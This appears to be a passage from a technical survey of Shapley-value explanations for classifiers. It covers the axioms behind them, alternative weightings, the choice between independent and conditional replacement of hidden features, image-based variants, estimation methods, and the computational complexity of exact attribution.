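*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves uniqueness by starting with the simplest games, whose value is a fixed amount if all the features in W are present and zero otherwise. By the dummy axiom, features outside W contribute zero. By symmetry, the features in W contribute equally, and by efficiency their contributions add up to the fixed amount, so each contributes that amount divided by |W|. Any Δ is a sum of such games, one for each interaction, so additivity fixes the contributions for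 Δ. The four axioms therefore imply the equal-share rule.

The dummy axiom is hard to object to, because a feature that never changes the expected score shouldn't be shown as an influence. Efficiency is useful because it puts every explanation on the scale of the class score, so a contribution of 0.2 means the same for two instances or two models. Single-feature removal breaks efficiency, since its contributions can add up to twice the change in the score or to zero.

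Symmetry seems just as natural when we know only the model. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) consider the four axioms too restrictive for many explanations. They argue that if we know one feature causes another, we might want to credit the cause. Their method averages only over orders that fit this causal knowledge, such as those in which causes come before their effects. This requires information from outside the model. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) regard the results' sensitivity to that information as a significant limitation.

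Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain what the first three mean for a prediction but don't interpret this one. It is convenient for ensembles because, if a random forest's score is the average of its trees' scores, each feature's contribution to the forest's prediction is the average of its contributions to the trees' predictions. But the uniqueness proof also applies the axiom to a single model, splitting Δ into interactions and dividing each one without regard to the others. Explaining a prediction doesn't obviously require that. Kumar and colleagues quote a textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

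A rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom without satisfying additivity. One such rule gives 0 to features that never change the score and divides Δ(N) equally among all the others. For the linear model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 at (1/2, 1/3), the contributions are +1 and −1, but this rule gives 0 and 0 because Δ(N) is 0. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for contributions to be useful in understanding an additive model.

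They argue that Shapley values can be just as uninformative about other models. Suppose that f multiplies the features together, and that the features are independent with an average of 0. If even one feature is unknown, the expected product is 0, so Δ(S) = 0 for every subset except N. The only interaction is among all the features, and each gets f(x)/n. For the instance (10, 1, 0.1), the product is 1 and every contribution is 1/3, although one value is a hundred times another. These contributions reflect the fact that the expected score stays at 0 until all three values are known, but they don't help somebody who wants to know which value to change.

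Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, derives the Shapley value without additivity by adapting a theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young that uses *consistency* instead. Consistency requires that if a feature's effect on the expected score is at least as large in one model as in another, whichever other features are known, then its contribution must be at least as large too. This is much easier to defend as a requirement on explanations than a statement about sums of games. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the popular Shapley-based method SHAP in 2017, claimed that consistency makes the symmetry axiom redundant, but van Batenburg gives a counterexample. One simple method that breaks symmetry is to reveal the features in the same fixed order every time. It satisfies consistency, efficiency and the dummy axiom, but for (1 OR 1) it gives 1/4 to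 one value and 0 to the other.

### Other ways to weight the subsets

The Shapley value takes the same weight for every subset size. Let mₖ be the average effect of revealing feature i when k other features are already known, with the average running over all subsets of that size. The subset formula then simplifies to

φᵢ = (m₀ + m₁ + … + mₙ₋₁) / n.

Removing one feature at a time puts all the weight on mₙ₋₁, and measuring each feature in isolation would put it all on m₀. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, see no reason for the weights to be equal. Some subset sizes may be more informative about a prediction than others, and some are harder to estimate.

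They tested this on a linear model with 100 features, each pair correlated at 0.6, using conditional replacement. To score a method, they revealed the features in order of absolute contribution, largest first, measured the gap between the expected and actual predictions after each step, and added up the gaps. A lower total means the method put the informative features first. The total was 1.65 for the Shapley value and 1.49 with all the weight on mₙ₋₁. But mₙ₋₁ was also the hardest to estimate, with an error of 9.23, compared with 6.16 for the Shapley value.

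Kwon and Zou's own method, WeightedSHAP, tries several weightings and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user chooses. With the total gap as the measure, it scored 0.77, with an estimation error of 7.90. It could not have scored worse than the Shapley value on this measure, because the Shapley value's equal weights are among the 13 options it tries. Results on measures it did not optimise are better evidence. On a fraud data set, a classifier given only the 14 features that WeightedSHAP ranked highest separated the two classes almost perfectly (0.995, where 1 is perfect), and the Shapley ranking did worse. However, Kwon and Zou had tripled the number of features in each real data set by adding artificial ones correlated with the originals, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to data whose features are less correlated. They also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed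 measure of a good attribution.

The uniqueness argument against other weights is that they break efficiency. With (1 OR 1), let w be the weight on m₀ and 1 − w the weight on m₁. Since m₀ is 1/4 and m₁ is 0, each feature's value is w/4, and the two values add up to w/2. This equals the actual rise of 1/4 only if w = 1/2. Kwon and Zou themselves state the general result that two methods are identical if they satisfy the other three axioms and their contributions always have the same total. They knowingly give up efficiency because multiplying every contribution by the same positive constant changes the total but not the ranking.

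That argument is fair if the user only wants a ranking. It is weaker if the user reads contributions as percentage points, because under another weighting they no longer add up to the change in the score. Comparisons are also a problem, because the published algorithm picks the weights by their performance on the instance being explained, so two instances may get different weights. A user who wants to compare patients, or two models' predictions for the same patient, has good reason to keep the equal weights.

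Efficiency alone doesn't uniquely determine the Shapley value. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of rules whose contributions always add up to Δ(N). One averages over orders whose probabilities may be unequal, and the other divides each interaction into shares that may be unequal. For (1 OR 1), if the first value comes first with probability p, the contributions are p/4 and (1 − p)/4, which add up to 1/4 for any p. Only equally probable orders, or equal shares, give the Shapley value for every game. They consider efficiency the one axiom that matters for explanations, because it ties the contributions to the prediction, and they find the case for the others much weaker.

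The uniqueness argument is also limited because the axioms take Δ as given. They determine how to divide the earnings of a game, but not which game to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that researchers have set up the game in many ways, using the model and the training data differently, and that these can give very different contributions for the same prediction. The paper concludes that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That goes too far, because for a fixed Δ there is still only one division that satisfies the axioms. But two people can compute exact Shapley values for the same classifier and instance and get different results if they fill in the unknown features differently.

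## Correlated features and the choice of replacement values

When features are correlated, "without the feature" can mean that the classifier doesn't receive the feature's value, or that the value can't be inferred from the other features either. Suppose a hospital records each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, and its classifier reads only the kilograms. If we hide the kilograms, the classifier has no information about the weight, but anyone who can see the pounds still knows it exactly.

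The choice of replacement values for the hidden feature determines which of these meanings a method uses. *Independent replacement* (also called marginal or interventional), which the 2008 method uses, ignores the features still known, so a patient who weighs 150 pounds may get 110 kilograms. *Conditional replacement* (also called observational) draws values from their distribution given the features still known, so the same patient always gets 68 kilograms. The two rules are guaranteed to give the same contributions only when the features are independent, though for some models they do so even when the features are copies of each other.

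### Two identical features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so its output doesn't depend on the second feature. The two features are always equal in the data, where (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. The score for the instance (1, 1) is 1, and the average score is 1/2.

| Known features | Expected score, independent replacement | Expected score, conditional replacement |
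|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. Independent replacement then sets x₁ to 0 half the time. Conditional replacement always sets it to 1, because x₂ is 1 and the two features are always equal.

That one difference changes the contributions whether we remove single features or all subsets:

| | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
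|---|---|---|
| Single-feature removal | (1/2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| All subsets (Shapley value) | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |

With independent replacement, removing x₁ lowers the score from 1 to 1/2 and removing x₂ changes nothing. The order in which we reveal the features doesn't affect these differences, so the Shapley values are also 1/2 and 0. With conditional replacement, removing either feature alone has no effect, because the other one determines its value. If we reveal them one by one, the first raises the expected score from 1/2 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature gets 1/4 when we average over the two orders.

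The conditional column has the same pattern as (1 OR 1), so conditional replacement doesn't distinguish redundancy in the data, as here, from redundancy in the function, as in that example. It also produces an interaction of 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2 between x₁ and x₂, although the model doesn't combine them. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) point out more generally in *PredDiff* that, for a regression model without interactions, the Shapley-based measure of interaction is guaranteed to be zero only under independent replacement.

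Exact copies are an extreme case, but the effect grows steadily with the correlation. Let both features be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and keep the model f = x₁. If we know only x₂, our best guess for x₁ is ρx₂, so conditional replacement gives the unused feature a Shapley value of ρx₂/2. For the instance (2, 2):

| Correlation ρ | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ | Single-feature removal of x₁ |
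|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Blücher and colleagues describe the same behaviour when they repeat one of their experiments with correlated features. As the correlation approaches 1, the Shapley value splits the credit evenly, while the contributions from single-feature removal go to zero. They count this in favour of single-feature removal, because any nonzero contribution must come from the model and not from the correlation. This is true, since replacing a feature that the model ignores can't change the score. But the same behaviour means that x₁ can get a contribution of zero even though the whole prediction depends on it.

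### Three backgrounds for independent replacement

When several features are missing at once, independent replacement can draw their values separately or take them all from the same row of the data. With the same data and the model f = x₁ OR x₂, drawing the two missing values separately gives the same result as before for (1 OR 1), an average score of 3/4 and contributions of 1/8 each. But half of the inputs in that average, (0, 1) and (1, 0), never occur in the data. If we take both values from the same row, we get only (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the average is 1/2 and the contributions are 1/4 each. For this model, conditional replacement gives the same contributions.

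The *background distribution* is the distribution from which a method draws its replacement values. Under independent replacement there are three common ones:

- *Uniform*: every combination of values is equally likely. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this in 2010.
- *Independent features*: each value is as common as it is in the data, but we draw every feature separately. This is the assumption in their paper of 2013 (often cited by its print year, 2014).
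- *Whole rows*: we pick a complete row of the data and copy the missing values from it.

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts existing methods by this choice. It lists the 2010 method as uniform, Quantitative Input Influence as drawing features separately, and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, as drawing the missing features jointly. The classification can depend on whether one goes by a paper's definitions or its algorithm. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) classifies the 2013 paper as using conditional replacement, probably because the paper defines removal as an expectation given the known values. To compute that expectation, however, Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat the features as independent.

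When 0 and 1 are equally common, the uniform background and the independent-features background coincide. They come apart if 1 is rare. Suppose the two features are still identical but equal 1 in only 20% of rows. For x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 1), we get:

| Background | Average score | Contribution of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Independent features | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Whole rows | 0.20 | 0.40 |

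The model and the instance are the same in all three rows, but the largest contribution is more than three times the smallest. Only replacing whole rows starts from the model's average score on the data, 0.20, so the other two methods will mislead a reader who takes a contribution as a departure from the usual prediction.

The choice of background affects the contributions even when the features are uncorrelated. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 1 or 2, and let p and q be the probabilities that x₁ and x₂ are 2. At (2, 2) the contributions are 1 − p and 1 − q, so they differ whenever p and q differ, even though the formula treats the two features alike. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree, and they seem right, because if x₁ is nearly always 2, then x₁ = 2 does little to explain why this score is above average.

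### The case for independent replacement

Janzing and colleagues think that independent replacement is correct in principle, as well as requiring less computation. In their best counterexample to the alternative, the model is f = x₁, and x₂ receives a contribution of 1/4, half of the total credit, even though changing x₂ never changes the output.

x₂ can receive credit even though the model ignores it and the Shapley value satisfies the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game, and in the game revealing x₂ when x₁ is unknown raises the expected score from 1/2 to 1. The axiom therefore guarantees zero credit for a feature that the model ignores only if we also use independent replacement. Sundararajan and Najmi had already noticed that conditional replacement can give credit to unused features. Janzing and colleagues add an explanation of why this is the wrong answer.

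Their account depends on the difference between seeing a value and setting it. If we *see* that x₂ is 1, we learn that x₁ is probably 1 too. If we *set* the input x₂ to 1 by typing it into the program, the entry for x₁ stays as it was. Janzing and colleagues argue that explaining a program is a matter of setting its inputs, since the inputs are what cause its output. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes "do" for a value that somebody sets, this gives

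E[output | do(x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where S contains the features we set and R the rest. On the right-hand side, X_R keeps the joint distribution that it has in the data, whatever x_S is. This is independent replacement with whole rows. The missing features stay correlated with each other and lose only their connection to the known ones.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features, such as income and age, from the numbers entered into the program. They make a causal claim only about the program, so their argument doesn't require knowing the causal relations between the true features.

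They also apply their argument to SHAP. The 2017 paper that introduced it defines removal by conditional replacement, but its software used independent replacement as an easier approximation. They think independent replacement is the right choice, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately are making it worse.

To support this with data, Janzing and colleagues ran both rules on linear models. They used simulated normal data with 3 and 10 features, and a data set of smartphone sensor readings from which they picked four features at random, three to predict the fourth. They measured each rule's error against the usual contributions for a linear model, βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), and independent replacement had much smaller errors. This result can't settle the dispute, because independent replacement is bound to give those contributions when it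 has enough data, and anyone who prefers conditional replacement would reject them as the standard. The sensor data do show that the two rules give different results on ordinary measurements as well as in constructed examples.

### The case for conditional replacement

The main objection to independent replacement is that it uses the model's scores for impossible inputs. In Dawson's Titanic table, no child served in the crew. If we remove a crew member's age by independent replacement, "child" still gets a weight of 5%, the share of children among everyone on board, so the explanation includes the model's score for a child in the crew. Nothing in the training data constrains this score, so two equally accurate models could give very different ones.

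In the example with two identical features, such scores decide everything. If outputs can only be 0 or 1, exactly four models return 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). They make the same prediction on every input that can occur, and differ only on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Here are their Shapley values at (1, 1), with whole rows as the background for independent replacement:

| Model | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0, 1) | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
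|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 | 0 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

No test on real data could distinguish these models. Conditional replacement gives them all the same explanation, whereas independent replacement gives three different explanations, based entirely on inputs that will never occur in practice.

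This also makes independent replacement easy to manipulate. Suppose x₂ is a feature that a lender isn't supposed to use. The lender can switch from the model x₂ to the model x₁, which reduces the contribution of x₂ from 1/2 to 0 without changing any customer's decision. Blücher and colleagues cite research on such attacks and regard them as an unavoidable result of ignoring the dependence between features.

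A defender of independent replacement can answer that these are four different programs. If x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors and one breaks, the input (1, 0) will occur, and the model x₁ will behave differently from the model x₂. Conditional replacement doesn't reveal this difference. So the disagreement is partly about which inputs matter. The four models behave identically on the inputs in the data, and if only those matter, it's hard to see why the models should have different explanations. But if the model may receive other inputs, users also need to know how it behaves on them.

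*Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) raises the same objection to *partial dependence plots*, which show the average prediction for each value of one feature, with the other features drawn independently of it. It replaces them with a conditional version, and in its example the new curve stays close to the average predictions observed in the data. For the model f = x₁, the ordinary plot for x₂ is a flat line at 1/2, while the conditional curve rises from 0 to 1. The rising curve correctly describes people in the data, since those with x₂ = 1 do get a score of 1, but it would mislead anyone who read it as the effect of x₂ on the model, which doesn't use x₂.

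### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make the choice depend on what the explanation is for. The Titanic data show what is at stake. Take a model that looks only at a person's sex and returns the survival rate for that sex, which is 73.2% for women and 21.2% for men. A man in the crew gets 21.2%, which is 11.1 points below the overall rate of 32.3%. If we treat his sex and his job as the two features, their Shapley values in percentage points are:

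| | Being male | Being in the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | −11.1 | 0 |
| Conditional replacement | −6.2 | −4.9 |

Since 97% of the crew were men, learning that someone was in the crew lowers the expected score from 32.3% to 22.6%. Conditional replacement attributes half of that drop to the job.

An engineer who wants to know whether the model would lose anything if the job column were removed needs the zero. The −4.9 would be misleading, since the model never reads that column. But the −4.9 is useful to someone who wants to know what sort of people the model gives low scores to, because it shows that crew members get low scores, even though their job is not the reason. The zero doesn't show this.

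Audits for discrimination are harder, because an auditor may want both answers. If a model does not use a person's ethnicity directly but relies on a postcode that largely reveals it, conditional replacement will give ethnicity a contribution and so draw attention to the problem. But it gives much the same result for a model that uses ethnicity directly. Independent replacement can distinguish the two models, unless someone has designed the model to defeat it. An auditor who suspects a proxy would therefore benefit from computing contributions with both methods.

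Independent replacement with whole rows is the better default for the narrower question of which inputs produced a particular score. Its weakness is that it depends on unrealistic inputs, but a user can check for that by looking at the altered inputs and their scores. The weakness of conditional replacement is harder to detect, because the output doesn't show whether a feature's credit comes from the model or from a correlation. Sarpong and Commey ask only that studies report which rule they used. Without that information, nobody can interpret the numbers.

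### Conditional replacement in images

Images were an early test of conditional replacement because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) adapted Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's single-feature removal method to images. They removed square patches of pixels, since they didn't expect a neural network to react much to the loss of one pixel, and drew the replacement for each patch from its distribution given the pixels around it.

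An image has far too many pixels to model their joint distribution directly. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore assume that a pixel depends mostly on its close neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image, so one model of small patches is enough for every position. For this model they use a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several correlated quantities.

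The algorithm works as follows, usually with an inner patch of 10 × 10 pixels and an outer patch of 14 × 14:

1. Choose an inner patch and place the outer patch around it, which leaves a ring two pixels wide between their edges.
2. Draw new values for the inner patch given the ring, put them into the image and run the classifier.
3. Repeat this 10 times and average the class scores.
4. Compute the weight of evidence between the original score and the average, and add it to the total of every pixel in the inner patch.
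5. Move to the next patch and continue until the patches have covered the image.
6. Divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that contained it.

The patches overlap, so each pixel's result is the average over all the patches that contain it. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference when they used more than 10 samples.

The result is a map in which red pixels support the class and blue pixels count against it. For a picture of a cockatoo that GoogLeNet labels correctly, the map shows the bird's face in red and parts of its body in blue, most likely because the network treats those parts as evidence for its second choice, a white wolf. In a picture of a balloon, the VGG network relies heavily on the basket. Its second choice is a parachute, and a square basket is a good way to tell the two apart. The method can also explain the activity of units inside a network, by removing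 parts of the image and measuring the change in a unit's value instead of the class score.

To compare the two replacement rules, Zintgraf and colleagues also tried independent replacement, filling patches with pixels from the same position in other images. Conditional replacement produced maps that were more concentrated on the object. Independent replacement gave high importance to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, for example in a picture of a saxophone. With conditional replacement, a patch is important only if it affects the class and is hard to predict from the ring of pixels around it.

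Zintgraf and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the example with two identical features is a reason for some caution. There, the model used only x₁, yet x₁'s contribution fell to zero because x₂ predicted it perfectly. Similarly, the network may use a smooth patch of brass to recognise a saxophone, but conditional replacement will assign the patch little importance because it can be reconstructed well from the ring. A tidier-looking map is not necessarily closer to what the network does, and the paper has no independent measure of which map is right.

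Zintgraf and colleagues also tried the method on brain scans, using a logistic regression classifier that separated HIV patients from healthy people with 69.3% accuracy. The resulting maps were less scattered than a plot of the classifier's weights and, unlike the weights, were specific to each patient. They claim no medical validity for the maps, which is appropriate given the classifier's low accuracy.

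The method is slow. On a graphics processor, one image took on average 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (Seo, Oh and Oh, 2018) gives the number of model calls as r × n² for an image n pixels wide and r samples per patch, which is 655,360 calls for 10 samples and a width of 256.

Seo and colleagues' version divides the image into 2 regions, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, and removes one region at a time. This takes 62 calls and about 5 seconds. In a picture of two dogs of different breeds, erasing the Samoyed lowers its class score from 70.63% to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog has little effect. The version is faster partly because it uses a cruder replacement, filling every removed region with random colours typical of the image's border, on the assumption that borders mostly show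 background. These colours don't depend on the pixels next to the region, so the replacement is no longer conditional as it was in the 2017 method.

Both versions still have the problem of single-feature removal that (1 OR 1) illustrates. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, show it with a picture of two zebras. They removed a zebra's head in one copy and parts of a body in two others, and gave each copy to five well-known networks. Four of the networks classified every copy as "zebra" with at least 99.7% confidence, and the fifth did so with at least 97%. Each copy still had enough stripes to be classified as a zebra, so no single part seemed to matter.

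Gu and Tresp also point out that a replaced patch can introduce new evidence, because neural networks sometimes react strongly to small artificial changes. Their alternative avoids replacement values by cutting out a patch, enlarging it to the size of a full image and having the network classify it alone. This assumes the network recognises objects at any size and position, and they acknowledge that it doesn't suit networks trained on centred images such as handwritten digits.

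### Filling in one feature or many

Blücher and colleagues separate the explanation method from the *imputer*, the model that supplies replacement values, so users can choose an imputer that suits their data. For handwritten digits, they used an image-generating neural network, and for a health survey of 14,407 people, they used a simpler method based on the distances between rows. They also show results with independent replacement throughout, but leave a detailed comparison of imputers to later work.

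They address redundancy by reporting interactions alongside the single contributions. For (1 OR 1) with independent features, they assign the whole change of 1/4 to the pair. All the interactions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, as Shapley values do. But there are exponentially many interactions, so in practice one stops at pairs or looks only at the features of greatest interest.

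Blücher and colleagues also make an argument about imputation that applies to any Shapley method. Removing one feature at a time means filling in a single value from all the others, which is about the easiest imputation task. The Shapley value also requires filling in inputs with almost every feature missing. Current imputers are poor at producing realistic inputs from so little information, so a Shapley value that uses conditional replacement in theory will still rely on unrealistic inputs in practice. This weakens the main argument for conditional replacement when there are many features, because conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs only as well as its imputer does.

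Using good replacement values requires many model calls, even when removing only one feature at a time. The digit experiments divide each image into about 50 regions and draw 600 replacements for each region, which comes to around 30,000 calls per image.

### Estimating the conditional distributions

Independent replacement needs no estimation, since one can copy values from the data. Conditional replacement needs a separate distribution for every subset of known features. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 2 such subsets, excluding those in which all or none are known, so 10 features require 1,022 distributions.

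Assuming that the data are normally distributed is the easiest way to get all of them at once. The only things to estimate are the mean of each feature and the covariance of each pair. If S is the set of known features and R the set of removed ones, then given x_S, the removed features are again normally distributed, with

mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR,

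where μ stands for means and Σ for blocks of the covariance matrix. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, knowing that one of them is 2 gives the other a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19. Independent replacement would draw it with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula is fast and exact if the assumption holds. But many features, such as ticket class, have only a few possible values and no bell curve.

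Janzing and colleagues describe a second estimator, which they take from work by Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) and which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It looks for rows of the data that resemble the instance on the known features. For each row it computes a distance d, which takes the scales and correlations of the features into account, and gives the row the weight

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²).

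It then fills in the missing features from each row in turn, runs the model and takes a weighted average of the scores. The *bandwidth* σ controls how similar a row must be to count much. At σ² = 0.1, the default in the software that Janzing and colleagues used, a row at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.29 and a row at distance 1 gets 0.007.

This works when few features are known and the data are plentiful. Ten known yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, so a data set of 1,000 rows has less than one row per combination on average. The user must either accept rows that don't match well, which moves the result towards independent replacement, or rely on a handful of rows and get a noisy estimate. Janzing and colleagues say the method can be accurate in low dimensions but takes far more computation than independent replacement.

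For decision trees, we can use the tree to approximate the conditional distribution with almost no extra computation. When the tree tests a missing feature, we follow both branches and weight each by the share of training rows that took it. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* warns that this approximation might have significant drawbacks in practice, and the two identical features show how it can fail. A tree for f = x₁ tests only x₁. If we know x₂ but not x₁, we give each branch half the weight and get 1/2, while the true conditional expectation is 1. The contributions are therefore (1/2, 0), the same as with independent replacement, because the tree doesn't record the correlation.

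One can also estimate the expected score directly, without modeling the distributions. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* hides some of the features in a row and trains a neural network to predict the model's score for the full row, minimizing the squared error. The prediction with the smallest expected error is the average score over all inputs that share the visible values, which is the conditional expectation we want. If the network trains on many different subsets, it can estimate the expected score for any of them in a single call, whereas an imputer would need hundreds of draws and a model call for each.

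The computation then moves from explaining each instance to training the network once, which saves time if there are many predictions to explain. However, the network's errors carry over into the contributions, and these errors are hard to check for the subsets that matter most. When many features are known, few or no rows share their exact values, so there is no observed average to compare the estimate with.

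## Why exact computation is exponential

Removing every subset of features can explain predictions that single-feature removal cannot, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features. The rule C = A₁ AND (A₂ = A₃) needed a table with seven rows. The same table for 20 features would have more than a million rows, and the expected score in some rows would be an average over hundreds of thousands of inputs.

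### Subsets and hidden values

Exact computation is slow for two reasons. One is the number of subsets, which is 2ⁿ for n features. Going through every order of the features would be even slower, since 20 features have about a million subsets but about 2.4 quintillion orders.

The other source of exponential growth is the values of the hidden features. To compute Δ(S), we run the classifier on every combination of values for the features outside S. If each feature has k possible values and S contains s features, there are kⁿ⁻ˢ combinations. The total over all subsets is (k + 1)ⁿ, because each feature is either known or takes one of k replacement values.

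| Features | Values per feature | Subsets | Terms | Distinct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 25,937,424,601 | 10,000,000,000 |

With 20 binary features, most of the 3.49 billion terms are repeats, because there are only 2²⁰ different inputs. A program that stores each score in a table therefore needs only about a million model calls. It can also avoid most of the additions by pairing the inputs that differ only in the first feature. In each pair, it keeps the score for the value that the instance has and replaces the other score with the average of the two. After the program does the same for every other feature, the table contains the expected score for every subset. The whole procedure takes about 10 million averages.

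Storing results avoids repeated evaluations, but the program still has to evaluate kⁿ distinct inputs and combine 2ⁿ expected scores. When features have many values, evaluating the inputs is the larger problem, as the last row of the table shows.

Filling in the hidden values with whole rows from a background data set reduces the number of model calls. With 100 background rows, each subset takes 100 calls, however many values the features have. But 20 features still need about 105 million calls, which take 29 hours at a thousand calls per second, and 30 features would take over three years.

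Exact values are therefore mostly available for small problems. Štrumbelj and Kononenko compared their approximation with exact contributions only on data sets with at most eight features, while the largest data set in their paper has 279. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also uses data with few features, so that going through all the subsets takes a reasonable time.

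### Retraining for every subset

The method that Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja proposed in 2009 avoids the hidden values altogether. For each subset S, it trains a new classifier on only the features in S and asks it to classify the instance:

Δ(S) = f_S(x) − f_∅(x),

where f_S is the new classifier's score and f_∅ is the score of a classifier trained without any features. Nothing is hidden from f_S, so there is nothing to average over, and each Δ(S) takes one training run and a model call.

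The number of subsets stays the same. With 20 features, this means training over a million classifiers, which takes 12 days at one second each. The training is needed only once because the same classifiers can be reused for other instances, but each additional feature doubles the time it takes.

Retraining also requires the original training data and the learning algorithm. An auditor who can only send inputs to a finished classifier has neither. Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave up retraining in 2010 partly because they wanted a method that works without knowing how the classifier was made.

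A more basic objection to retraining is that it explains a family of models instead of the given one. Suppose again that the Titanic data contain two identical columns for sex, and that a decision tree uses only the first. If we retrain without that column, the new tree uses the copy and predicts just as well. The two columns then get equal contributions, even though the original tree never uses the second. Retraining is useful for finding which features carry information the learning algorithm can use, but it misdescribes the original tree. With neural networks, chance also affects Δ(S), because two training runs on the same data can produce different networks.

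### Could a cleverer exact method exist?

The brute-force calculation is slow, but exact methods can be faster for some models. For a linear model, the formula βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) gives each contribution in two operations.

A method that can only call the model has no shortcut to the exact contributions. With n binary features and a uniform background, the contributions add up to f(x) minus the average score over all 2ⁿ inputs. If the method skips even one input, the score there could be 0 or 1, and the total depends on which it is, so an exact method must evaluate every input. The skipped score can change the total by only 1/2ⁿ, about one millionth for 20 features, so this argument doesn't rule out a good approximation.

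A method that uses the model's internal structure might be faster. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. To show that a problem probably has no such method, they prove that it is at least as hard as a large class of other problems.

The relevant class is *#P* (pronounced "sharp P"), which contains problems that involve counting solutions when any single candidate is easy to check. A typical example is counting the inputs that make a logical formula true. A problem is *#P-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in #P. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

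Exact contributions are at least as hard to compute as these counts. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, derive the connection from the efficiency axiom. For a classifier that returns 0 or 1 and a uniform background,

number of inputs with output 1 = 2ⁿ × (f(x) − the sum of the contributions).

For (1 OR 1), this gives 4 × (1 − 1/4) = 3, and three of the four possible inputs do make the OR true. Anyone who could quickly compute contributions for arbitrary formulas could therefore also quickly count their solutions.

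Game theorists ran into this difficulty long before anyone used Shapley values to explain classifiers. Arenas and colleagues cite several works, including Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in which computing the Shapley value turned out to be #P-hard. But we can't determine from results about games in general which classifiers are hard to explain, because every classifier gives rise to a particular kind of game.

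### Contributions and expected predictions

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) show that when features are independent and take finitely many values, computing all the contributions is as hard as computing the model's expected prediction, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. This holds for any model whose predictions take polynomial time.

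One direction follows from efficiency, as with the counts. The other is more surprising, because it replaces exponentially many expected scores with a few. The proof amounts to revealing features by flipping coins. Reveal each feature with probability q, and draw the hidden ones from the background distribution. When the features are independent, this is just an ordinary expected prediction in which the instance's own values have become more common. It is also an average over subsets:

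expected prediction at q = the sum over k of qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · Tₖ,

where Tₖ is the total of the expected scores for all subsets with k features. Using n + 1 different values of q gives n + 1 linear equations, and solving them gives all the totals.

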